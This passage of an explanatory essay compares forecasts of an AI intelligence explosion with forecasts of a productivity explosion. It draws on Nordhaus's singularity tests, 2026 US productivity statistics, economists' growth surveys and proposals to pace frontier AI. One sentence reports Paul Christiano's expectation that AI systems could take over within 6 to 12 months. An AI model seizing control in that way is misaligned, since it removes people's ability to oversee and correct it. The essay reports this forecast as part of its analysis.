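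If computing's share of the economy stays constant, that limits how much it can add to growth. If computing accounts for 4 percent of the economy and the effective amount of it grows by 50 percent a year, it adds about 2 percentage points to growth, which would be a large boost but not an explosion. Quiggin finds it somewhat more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. Most of the money invested in giant data centres would then be lost. He adds that nobody can be certain, and that superintelligent agents, if they emerged, would grow so fast that they would take over the economy.

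He had noticed the same unevenness in 2005, when he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. His copy took six weeks to reach Australia from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time, even though he could download many books in minutes.

The past elasticity reflects demand for computing that people used as a tool. AI that could do whole jobs would also compete for the money companies now spend on wages, a far larger market. Whether the elasticity stays near 1 therefore depends partly on whether AI can do those jobs, which again depends on weak links.

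Another version of the objection is that people will have enough. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes expected that growth would leave his generation's grandchildren wondering how to fill their leisure. Nordhaus notes that nearly a century later, people show no sign of having enough goods or leisure.

People might also prefer to buy some things from other people rather than machines. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. Cunningham replies that such a preference would protect some jobs without limiting the output of everything else. He also thinks this preference runs against the trend of the past two centuries, in which people replaced local musicians with recordings and local furniture-makers with catalogues.

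Cunningham's reply works for quantities of goods but less well for GDP. If food, cars and computers became almost free, people might spend most of their money on the services that still needed a human. Those services would make up most of GDP and hold back its measured growth, even as factories produced a hundred times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same distinction, so they describe the industrial explosion in terms of physical production, not GDP. An industrial explosion might therefore fall short of a productivity explosion in the official statistics.

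### Short bursts in different industries

Most past technologies raised productivity in bursts within particular industries. Once a new machine became good enough to be worth buying, the industry that used it improved quickly until the gain was complete. This happened in factories with electric motors and later with computer-controlled machines. Steady progress in AI could similarly produce a sudden improvement in programming, another in customer service some years later, and another in warehouses after that.

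The effect on the whole economy depends on how many of these bursts happen at once. If an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy raises its productivity by 20 percent a year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to national growth. If such industries take turns, with each burst lasting five years, national growth is permanently 0.4 points higher and few people notice. If twenty of them burst at the same time, growth is 8 points higher for five years and then falls back.

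AI might be more likely than earlier technologies to cause many bursts at the same time, because one model can serve thousands of occupations and an improvement reaches all its users at once. But even simultaneous bursts would produce only a one-off gain unless AI kept finding new things to improve. That requires one of the loops described above, in which extra output or new ideas lead to still more.

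## What the productivity figures show

If AI were setting off bursts of productivity in many industries at once, national statistics should eventually show it. Nordhaus identified changes that would occur in his growth model as an economy approached a singularity, then checked whether they were happening in the United States. He first circulated his paper in 2015, revised it in January 2017, and published the final version in 2021.

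The 2017 draft has six tests, but the list varies between versions. A reader's summary in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* includes faster wage growth and falling prices for capital goods. In place of these, the 2017 draft has a test of the elasticity of substitution and a check for errors in the statistics.

The overall answer hardly changed between the 2015 draft and the 2017 results. Hanson reported in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data in the 2015 draft contradicted four of the six predictions. In 2017, four tests were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive. Both positive tests suggested that growth would not reach Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent a year for about a century or more. In the introduction to the published paper, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus tentatively concludes that the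 Singularity is not near and says the tests can give early warning of it. The 2017 results use data ending between 2012 and 2016, so they describe the American economy before companies had large language models.

The first test is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, so that ever cheaper computing can keep replacing labour. The data for capital as a whole were inconclusive. For information capital, such as computers and software, Nordhaus found evidence of a value above 1, although the value for information equipment may have dropped below 1 since 2000. Statistical agencies don't publish this elasticity, so there is no official figure for 2026. Economists have to estimate it from past changes in prices and quantities.

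Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the products that improve fastest. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, the products whose prices fell most tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending over time. This slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products also fell in price, but their share of spending rose.

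### Productivity growth

The second and most direct test is whether productivity growth is rising. An economy can't approach a singularity without faster growth, which in Nordhaus's model comes from productivity. A rise would be weak evidence by itself, though, because it could have many other causes. Nordhaus looked at total factor productivity by decade from 1890 and found that its growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s, then fell, and averaged only 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. He called this test "decidedly negative".

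The latest official figures for labour productivity in American businesses outside farming come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Since early 1947 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
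| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before. If growth had stayed at 1.5 percent a year, an hour of work would now produce about 4.5 percent less than it does. But this improvement only brings growth back to its average since 1947. Growth of 6.6 percent a year, three times that average, would fit the working definition of a productivity explosion. Growth has been lower since its peak in 2024, although AI systems have become far more capable.

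Productivity growth looks better in the third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but quarterly figures vary widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had put first-quarter growth at only 0.3 percent. In November it raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and it will revise the third-quarter estimate on 8 December.

These figures don't show how much of the growth comes from AI. The faster period began about three years before ChatGPT's release, and some of the growth may come from extra equipment. The figures cover about 76 percent of GDP and leave out government and nonprofit institutions, so they would exclude any effect of AI in state schools or nonprofit hospitals.

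### Capital's share of income

The third test is whether capital receives a growing share of national income, as it would if machines were taking over more of the work. In Nordhaus's simulation, the level to watch for is about 80 percent. He found that the share had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by almost 0.5 a year since 2000. At the rate since 2000, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years. He thought the true rise was probably smaller, because some researchers attribute much of the recorded rise to housing or measurement errors.

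In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 53.0 percent of business output outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had earlier published a lower figure, 52.8 percent, for the second quarter. Because the bureau now calls 53.0 percent the record low, its autumn revision must have raised the second-quarter figure to at least that level.

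Nordhaus counts all income that doesn't go to labour as capital's share. By that measure, capital's share is now 47 percent. At his rate of 0.47 points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80 percent, which puts the date in the late 2090s, much as before. If the ratio of capital income to labour income instead keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it would take only slightly longer, about 80 years.

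Two quarters are far too short to establish a trend, and extrapolating from them can give a very different date. Labour's share fell by 0.7 points in half a year, and if that continued, capital's share would reach 80 percent by about 2050. That fall is calculated from the bureau's first estimate of labour's share in the first quarter of 2026, 53.7 percent, which dates from before the revision.

The record low in labour's share also has explanations that don't involve AI. GDN Online reports that the share has been falling for decades, and lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes. A fall in labour's share together with much faster growth would be a more telling sign, because Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would cause both. So far, productivity growth has stayed close to its long-run average.

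Wages accelerate in Nordhaus's simulation, but in the United States growth in real hourly pay slowed from 2.2 percent in 2024 to 1.4 percent in 2025 and 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Unlike in his model, workers' share of income is falling because their pay is growing slowly.

### The amount of capital and its kind

Nordhaus's fourth test compares the stock of capital with output. As computing gets better and cheaper, companies should accumulate it so quickly that the total capital stock, adjusted for quality, grows faster and faster relative to output. In the American data, the ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 and then levelled off. Information capital had risen modestly relative to output, but there was too little of it to raise the overall ratio.

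The fifth test is whether information capital is a growing share of all capital. That share should approach 100 percent near the singularity. Nordhaus counted this as the other positive test. The share was rising, mainly because of intellectual property such as software, while the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. He projected the trend since 1960 and found that information capital would still be below 80 percent of the total after another hundred years.

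Neither test has an official 2026 result, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, estimates the capital stock only once a year, and the quarterly productivity release doesn't include investment in computing. Data-centre construction has probably raised information capital's share since Nordhaus wrote, but the stock changes more slowly than spending. If a company spends the same amount every year on chips that last five years and on buildings that last fifty, it ends up with roughly ten times as much capital in buildings as in chips. Information capital could therefore remain a small part of the total even after a very large computing boom.

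Cloud computing makes the fifth test harder to apply. A company that buys servers is making an investment, while one that rents the same computing power is buying a service. In the preliminary paper *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) identify this as one source of error in measuring AI. They suggest following the share of income that goes to AI capital and how quickly the cost of renting that capital changes. These would be closer to what Nordhaus wanted to know than the total stock of computers and software, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

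### Whether the tests would give warning

The economist Philip Trammell has updated Nordhaus's analyses and added some similar measures. In an interview on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, he said that all of them were as flat as when Nordhaus measured them. He called this unsurprising, because the tests can lag badly. They mostly detect a singularity that has already started.

If automation spreads gradually through the economy, several economic measures should start to move together well before growth becomes extreme. But if an intelligence explosion comes first and reaches other industries late, these measures might give almost no warning.

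Trammell looked for an earlier sign in the "network-adjusted capital share" of each product. This is the share of the price that ultimately goes to owners of capital, including those at the product's suppliers and at the suppliers' own suppliers. In his example, a café sells a coffee for $5, of which $1 goes to its staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers. The capital share within the café is 50 percent, but if $2.40 of the suppliers' $3 ultimately goes to capital, the network-adjusted share is $3.40 of the $5, or 68 percent.

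Following every payment by hand would be hopeless, but the national accounts include tables of what each industry buys from the others. If k lists the share of each industry's sales that goes directly to capital, and the matrix B shows how much each industry buys from every other per dollar of sales, the full shares are

k + kB + kB² + ... = k(I − B)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the industry's own capital income, the second is that of its suppliers, and so on back along the chain.

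A product with a share of 1 would need no human labour anywhere in its supply chain, so machines could keep producing it without people. If semiconductors approached this point, cheap chips could then speed up the automation of everything else, so the rise in semiconductors' share would give warning of the boom. Trammell found that the shares had hardly moved. For semiconductors, capital and labour each receive about half, as they always have, although data this detailed come out only every five years and are always well out of date.

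The Stanford Digital Economy Lab includes these shares in its monthly tracker, along with real interest rates on safe assets. If people expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Interest rates could therefore rise years before the growth arrived, if savers expected it.

National data can also miss a change that has begun elsewhere. Trammell notes that some Japanese industries are more automated than American ones, so American companies could automate further, perhaps quickly. He compares this with eighteenth-century France, where the Physiocrats, a group of economists, drew up the first known tables of payments between industries but would have learned more by watching England. Many of them believed that all real wealth came from the land and saw the growth of cities and early industry as a move in the wrong direction.

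One participant in the forum discussion objects that Nordhaus uses fairly little data, all of it recent by the standards of economic history, and relies heavily on one model of how technology changes growth. The same person still counts the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, which seems fair. The projections to 2100 are reliable only if old trends continue, but the tests show that the kind of singularity Nordhaus describes was not under way when he measured.

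### From faster coding to national output

Studies of individual tasks find much larger gains than the national figures do. A July 2026 study by He and co-authors reported that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from 802 software developers had reached 2.09 times its baseline. A pull request can change one line or thousands, so this result is only a rough guide to how much useful software the developers produced.

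In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Releases could have risen less than coding activity because coding is only part of the work. If coding was originally about 36 percent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 percent, provided the other steps took as long as before. Those steps might be deciding what to build, checking other people's changes and testing the product. Developers may also have used AI to start projects that they never finished.

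More releases don't necessarily make a company more money. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 percent. That share could stay flat even if the effects grew, because a company that reported a small effect last year and a large one this year counts the same both times. Competition can also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, which would raise the country's output without raising their profits.

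A profitable use of AI can also do little for the country as a whole. Trammell describes work by James Bessen and a co-author, who say companies increasingly use research to take business from one another. Trammell imagines that without Amazon, everyone would shop at Walmart and be only slightly worse off. Amazon's logistics could then be worth billions to its owners while adding little to national output. If companies use AI mainly to win customers from their rivals, adding up their gains would overstate the gain to the economy.

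The effect on the national figures would be small even if all the extra software were useful. If programming accounts for 2 percent of an economy's output and AI raises programming output by 30 percent, total output rises by 0.6 percent. Spread over three years, this adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised its productivity growth figures for both 2024 and 2025 by that amount, so nobody could reliably detect such an effect in the national total.

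Small gains now don't rule out large ones later, because helping workers and replacing them have very different effects on output per hour of work. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft that needs two pilots. Automating one pilot's job doubles the number of flights per pilot, and automating the other's makes it infinite, because the aircraft no longer needs a pilot. The whole economy wouldn't make such a jump, since airlines would still employ mechanics and cabin crew. But an industry could show modest gains for years while AI assisted its workers, then much larger ones once AI could work alone.

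### What GDP misses

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that productivity was already exploding because of apps and new devices, but that the statistics did not measure it. If he was right, the national figures would be weak evidence of whether productivity was exploding. Nordhaus designed his sixth test to check this possibility.

He agrees that the statistics understate growth in some industries, and mobile phones are a clear example. But an error matters for total output only if it affects final products, the ones people buy for their own use. Suppose a bakery uses an AI system to plan its work, and the statistics miss a large improvement in that system. The bakery now sells more bread with apparently the same inputs, so its measured productivity rises. The statistics record the gain under the bakery instead of the AI company, but the total still includes the extra bread.

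Hidden progress in information technology should therefore appear as faster growth of total factor productivity in other industries. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this up to 2014. The figures for 2026 allow only a partial update because they measure labour productivity rather than total factor productivity. Labour productivity in American manufacturing, which includes some computer makers but mostly produces other things, fell by 0.4 percent in 2023, then rose by 0.3 percent in 2024, 1.8 percent in 2025 and 0.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Large unmeasured gains from AI don't seem to be reaching factories.

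Final products are harder to measure. If a chatbot subscription stays at the same price while the chatbot gets much better, the statistics may record no growth. Growth figures weight each product by its share of spending, so the size of the error depends on how much people spend on the product. If households spend 0.5 percent of their budgets on AI services, and what they get per dollar triples every year without being recorded, counting the improvement would add only about half a percentage point to annual consumption growth.

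That method does not work for free services such as Facebook, Kurzweil's example, because a product with no price has no weight. It can also go wrong when a free product replaces a paid one. If people stop buying a $50 reference book because an AI system answers their questions for free, recorded spending falls even though they are better informed.

Trammell argues that new products cause a deeper problem that would remain even if statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly. He imagines an economy whose only product is horses. People ride them, drink their milk and use their skins. Any sensible index of real consumption doubles when the number of horses doubles, so it grows without limit as the number of horses does. But someone with unlimited horses might still be worse off than a middle-class American today, whose measured consumption is finite. Similarly, many people would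 not give up a modern laptop for any number of loaves of bread in 1800.

Growth in real GDP can't fully describe a change in living standards when the products themselves change. It could overstate the benefit of an explosion in which machines made more and more of the same goods, because people would soon have enough of them. It could also greatly understate the benefit of a few new inventions. If AI led to a cheap drug that prevented most cancers, GDP would include sales of the drug but not the value people put on the extra years of life. The drug might even reduce measured health spending.

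The statistics are much less likely to be missing an explosion in the production of familiar goods and services. If true growth were 10 percent a year and the official figure were 2 percent, real output after ten years would be more than twice the recorded amount. If AI services were the only source of the error, and their quality per dollar tripled every year, they would have to make up about 7 percent of all spending.

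To hide an acceleration in growth, statisticians would also have to miss more than they used to. If they had always understated growth by one percentage point a year, a true rise from 3 to 10 percent would still appear as a rise from 2 to 9. Even if the error had grown along with the economy, a country producing twice as many houses and cars would have used far more materials and energy, and that increase would appear in other statistics.

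## What each reading implies for forecasting

Forecasting an intelligence explosion means estimating when AI will be able to do AI research without people, and whether progress will keep speeding up after that. Forecasting a productivity explosion means estimating when economic growth will pass a stated rate. The same person could reasonably answer 2028 for one and 2060, or never, for the other.

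An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent annual growth, in 3.8 years at Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent, and in 2.6 years at 30 percent. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. A country that becomes twice as rich in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that becomes ten times as rich grows by 16.6 percent a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times as rich after 30 years.

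### When AI will do its own research

Forecasts of AI capability have recently moved a long way in both directions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. It published a new model in December 2025. The Japanese editor 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for AI that develops software almost on its own and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. He attributes the change to physical limits that the new model includes, such as shortages of electricity and chips.

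METR's report on Anthropic prompted the project to revise its forecast again. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post on the blog thezvi, covers the update. One of the project's milestones is an SAR, an AI system that can fully automate AI research and development. The post's author disagrees with the project and puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, which implies that the project puts it at 50 percent or more. An SAR is harder to build than an automated programmer, so the project's forecast moved more than three years closer in eleven months.

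The author would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down. He thinks the recent moves towards earlier dates are broadly right, but worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027. He also complains that many forecasters should have moved their dates up months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace. That is a fair criticism of the forecasters' methods, though an outside check is still better evidence than a company's statements about itself.

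According to the post, Paul Christiano also now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. In 2021 he expected a four-year doubling of world output to come before a one-year doubling. A takeover that soon would leave no time for a four-year doubling, and the order of events would be much closer to what Yudkowsky predicted in their discussion.

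Broader milestones usually get later dates. In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was 2062, and by April 2026 it was 2032, according to O'Neill and colleagues. The criteria include physical skill, such as assembling a model car from instructions, so AI that could only do research wouldn't qualify. In a 2023 survey, computer scientists gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every cognitive and physical task by 2047.

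Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The joke fits the 2023 survey quite well, but it doesn't fit the Metaculus date, which moved 30 years earlier in six years. A date that is always 20 years away would move one year later every year.

Economists have also given odds on how fast AI will progress by 2030. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey them from October 2025 to February 2026, asking whether a slow, moderate or rapid scenario would fit best. In the rapid scenario, AI cuts years of research to months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

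| Forecast made | Who made it | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Computer scientists | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | AI develops software almost on its own | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Rapid scenario | 14% by 2030 |
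| April 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | 2032 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI fully automates AI research | At least 50% in 2027 (implied) |

Only the last row's forecast is about the event that would close the research loop. Even if that event happens, an explosion might not follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the number of AI researchers.

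### How much AI will add to growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the highest from GATE, a model built by Epoch AI. Between them are forecasts by international organisations, the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and academics such as Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

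| Forecast | What it measures | Extra growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US total factor productivity | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | US productivity and GDP | 0.15 |
| IMF | European productivity | 0.2 |
| OECD (2025) | Labour productivity in countries such as the US and UK | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity | just under 1.5 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years | Output | about 16 |
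| GATE, standard settings | World output | about 27 |

Cunningham's table gives 18 and 30 for the last two, but those are total growth rates, so the figures here exclude ordinary growth. The rows still don't measure quite the same thing. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose forecast is on his list, assume that a gain in total factor productivity eventually raises labour productivity by about 1.5 times as much, because companies also invest more.

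The list contains fewer independent estimates than it seems to. The IMF's economists used Acemoglu's method, and Penn Wharton's forecast shares his assumption that only 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI will be worth automating. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements calculated that AI could make GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, but they took the productivity boost they assumed partly from Goldman Sachs.

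People in the AI industry expect more. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. They also quote the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks annual growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Ten years at 30 percent would make an economy almost 14 times as large. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Yet Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

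### The assumptions behind the spread

Acemoglu's forecast comes from multiplying a few numbers. About 20 percent of tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI, and companies find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, so AI affects 4.6 percent of all tasks and saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each. His forecast of a 0.71 percent productivity gain over ten years implies that labour is about 57 percent of all costs, since 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 is about 0.0071.

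Goldman Sachs expects labour productivity to rise by about 15 percent over ten years. Dividing by the conversion factor of 1.5 gives a gain of about 10 percent in total factor productivity, or 14 times Acemoglu's figure. Goldman Sachs thinks AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, more than five times Acemoglu's share of tasks. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 2.6, comes from a larger gain on each piece of work.

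Acemoglu's method can't predict an explosion, whatever the inputs. Even if AI did every task and labour became free, his formula would give a gain of 57 percent over ten years, or about 4.6 percent a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it omits the feedback loops that the high forecasts depend on, in which extra output pays for more AI and AI speeds up invention.

Korinek and Suh assume that tasks vary in complexity and that AI can do more complex ones as computing power grows. If AI can do all of them within 20 years, growth reaches about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. If it takes only five years, growth reaches about 19 percent a year, which doubles output every four years. Faster automation therefore changes the date when growth accelerates much more than the eventual growth rate.

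GATE's forecast also depends on investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes the model as an attempt to bridge the gap between economists and AI practitioners. GATE assumes that a planner invests whatever would be best for a typical household over its lifetime. For 2025, that meant spending about $25 trillion on AI, roughly a fifth of world output. Actual investment was far lower, so the standard result describes a world that invested much more in AI than ours did. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

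Moll and Imas regard growth of 4 to 5 percent as a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say they aren't making a forecast. They expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, but they argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces, instead of shifting to scarce goods or human services.
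- Companies invest enough to produce the extra output, and somebody buys it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology also improves explosively.

The five conditions aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate most work would probably also automate most research. If they were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. The last condition may not be necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth passed 30 percent a year through investment in AI workers alone, with no improvement in technology.

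*AI anxiety*, a February 2026 newsletter, cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath's point that growth can stay modest if households respond to higher productivity by working less. That would lower GDP but not output per hour, so a productivity explosion could happen while GDP growth looked ordinary. Once machines did most of the work, though, shorter human hours would hardly reduce output.

### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

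Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI will improve. The study asked people to forecast growth in each of the three AI scenarios. It was testing a claim much like that of O'Neill and colleagues, that growth forecasts differ mainly because people expect different AI progress.

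| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast for the rapid scenario comes close to a tripling of the growth rate, and that includes the superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Even the median economist's high-end forecast for 2045–2049, which growth was given a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, was only 7 percent. The economists' most common reason for not expecting faster growth was that companies would take a long time to adopt AI, as they had with electricity and personal computers.

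News about AI capability would therefore barely change a typical economist's growth forecast. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. If they raised that to 50 percent and changed nothing else, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5 percent to about 2.9 percent. This calculation treats the medians as averages.

Both explanations of the disagreement can be right. Published forecasts often make different assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues gave all their respondents the same scenarios. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey, which weakens its results. The survey also ended in February 2026, months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled. That report might change the odds of the rapid scenario, but it is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals and builders would use the technology.

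### Interest rates and bets

People who expect to be much richer save less, and a standard formula links that expectation to the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) on safe assets:

r = ρ + γg

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is how strongly people prefer to spend now, and γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent.

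If savers came to expect 2 percent growth for ten years and 10 percent for the next twenty, the 30-year real interest rate would immediately rise from 3 percent to about 8.3 percent. A bond promising a single inflation-protected payment in 30 years would lose almost four-fifths of its value. Anyone who foresaw this could profit greatly by betting against such bonds, so low long-term rates are some evidence that wealthy investors don't expect an explosion.

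High rates would be harder to interpret. People who expected AI to kill them would also stop saving, so rates could rise because of either hope or fear. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could push rates up too. But workers who expected the fall in wages that Korinek and Suh describe might save more, which would hold rates down. The prospect of better things to buy might also hold rates down. In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell argued that extra spending could stay valuable even for rich people if AI produced something as desirable as an immortality pill.

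Moll and Imas have bet that American real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet tests a weaker claim than the one in their article. If growth jumped to 10 percent and stayed there for seven years, output per person would almost double and they would still win.

### One future, scored both ways

Suppose that in 2028 an AI can do all of its laboratory's AI research, and that capabilities then improve faster every year until about 2032. Elsewhere, adoption is slow because regulators take years to approve new uses and many companies keep their old systems. American output per hour grows by 2.2 percent a year through 2028, and then the growth rate rises by 0.3 percentage points every year. Population and hours worked stay the same.

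Someone forecasting an intelligence explosion would date it to 2028 or soon after. The AI Futures Project's odds for 2027 would look only slightly early. The Metaculus question might stay open well past 2032 if robots remained clumsy.

By 2035, productivity would be growing at 4.3 percent a year. AI would have added an average of about 0.8 percentage points a year over the ten years from 2026, which is within the OECD's range, well above Penn Wharton's forecast and far below GATE's. The OECD's forecast would be accurate even though its economists assumed AI that cuts the cost of a task by about 30 percent, not AI that does research by itself, so an accurate growth forecast wouldn't show that its author had understood AI.

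From 2027 to 2041, growth would average about 4 percent, at the lower end of Moll and Imas's baseline, and the two would have won their bet. In 2043, productivity growth would pass 6.6 percent, three times its average since 1947. By the working definition, the productivity explosion would begin then, 15 years after the intelligence explosion. If growth kept rising at the same pace, it wouldn't reach Nordhaus's 20 percent until 2088.

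Even with this cautious assumption about adoption, growth would average almost 8 percent in the late 2040s, more than the median economist's high-end forecast for the rapid scenario. Economists who expect slow adoption therefore also have to explain why growth would level off.

### What would change each forecast

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests three things for growth forecasters to watch. The first is whether pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain, which would mean AI was taking over work that had seemed too hard for it. The others are how much regulated industries such as health care use AI, and whether companies get more patents for each dollar of research.

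Some of the most impressive AI results are relevant mainly to the research loop. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says AI went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He argues that AI research also rewards persistence and has many easy discoveries left, so AI could improve at it just as suddenly. If he is right, forecasters should expect automated research sooner, but a mathematical proof by itself adds almost nothing to GDP.

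| Observation | Forecast of an intelligence explosion | Forecast of a productivity explosion |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's progress keeps speeding up while its chips and staff stay the same | Much sooner | Somewhat sooner |
| AI does nearly all AI research, but progress slows | Later or never | Little change if existing AI can already do most jobs |
| AI solves more famous mathematical problems | Somewhat sooner | Little change |
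| Hospitals and builders start using AI much faster | Little change | Sooner |
| Cheap robots can work in any home or factory | Little change | Much sooner |
| Computing takes a rising share of all spending | Slightly sooner, because it pays for more chips | Sooner |
| Long-term real interest rates rise sharply | Little change | Sooner, if fear and borrowing aren't the cause |
| Productivity grows by more than 6.6 percent for several years | Little change | It has probably begun |
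| War or an accident cuts off the supply of advanced chips | Later | Later |

A sudden change in one of these measures should count for less than a lasting one. No finite run of data can prove that growth is heading for a mathematical singularity, but several years of 20 percent growth would show that Nordhaus's threshold had been reached. A laboratory could test automated research just as clearly by having AI develop its next model without help from its researchers, then letting outsiders compare the result with models that people had helped to build.

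Weak productivity figures can mislead for a few years. *AI anxiety* describes the "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend heavily on data, retraining and new ways of working, and measured productivity can fall before it rises. A growth forecaster therefore shouldn't rule out a boom because of two poor years during a large investment programme. But if companies had finished that spending and productivity growth was still near 2 percent five years later, the J-curve would no longer explain the weak growth.

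## What each reading implies for policy

People who expect an intelligence explosion will mostly want rules for a few AI laboratories, while those who expect a productivity explosion will worry more about wages, taxes and power supplies, which concern nearly every part of government.

### Calls to slow the frontier

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability comes into existence, in one country or worldwide.

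Anthropic's chief executive made a similar call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, democratic governments to govern the pace together with industry, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

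On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law for the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would require them to:

- assess the risks of a new model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and report serious incidents
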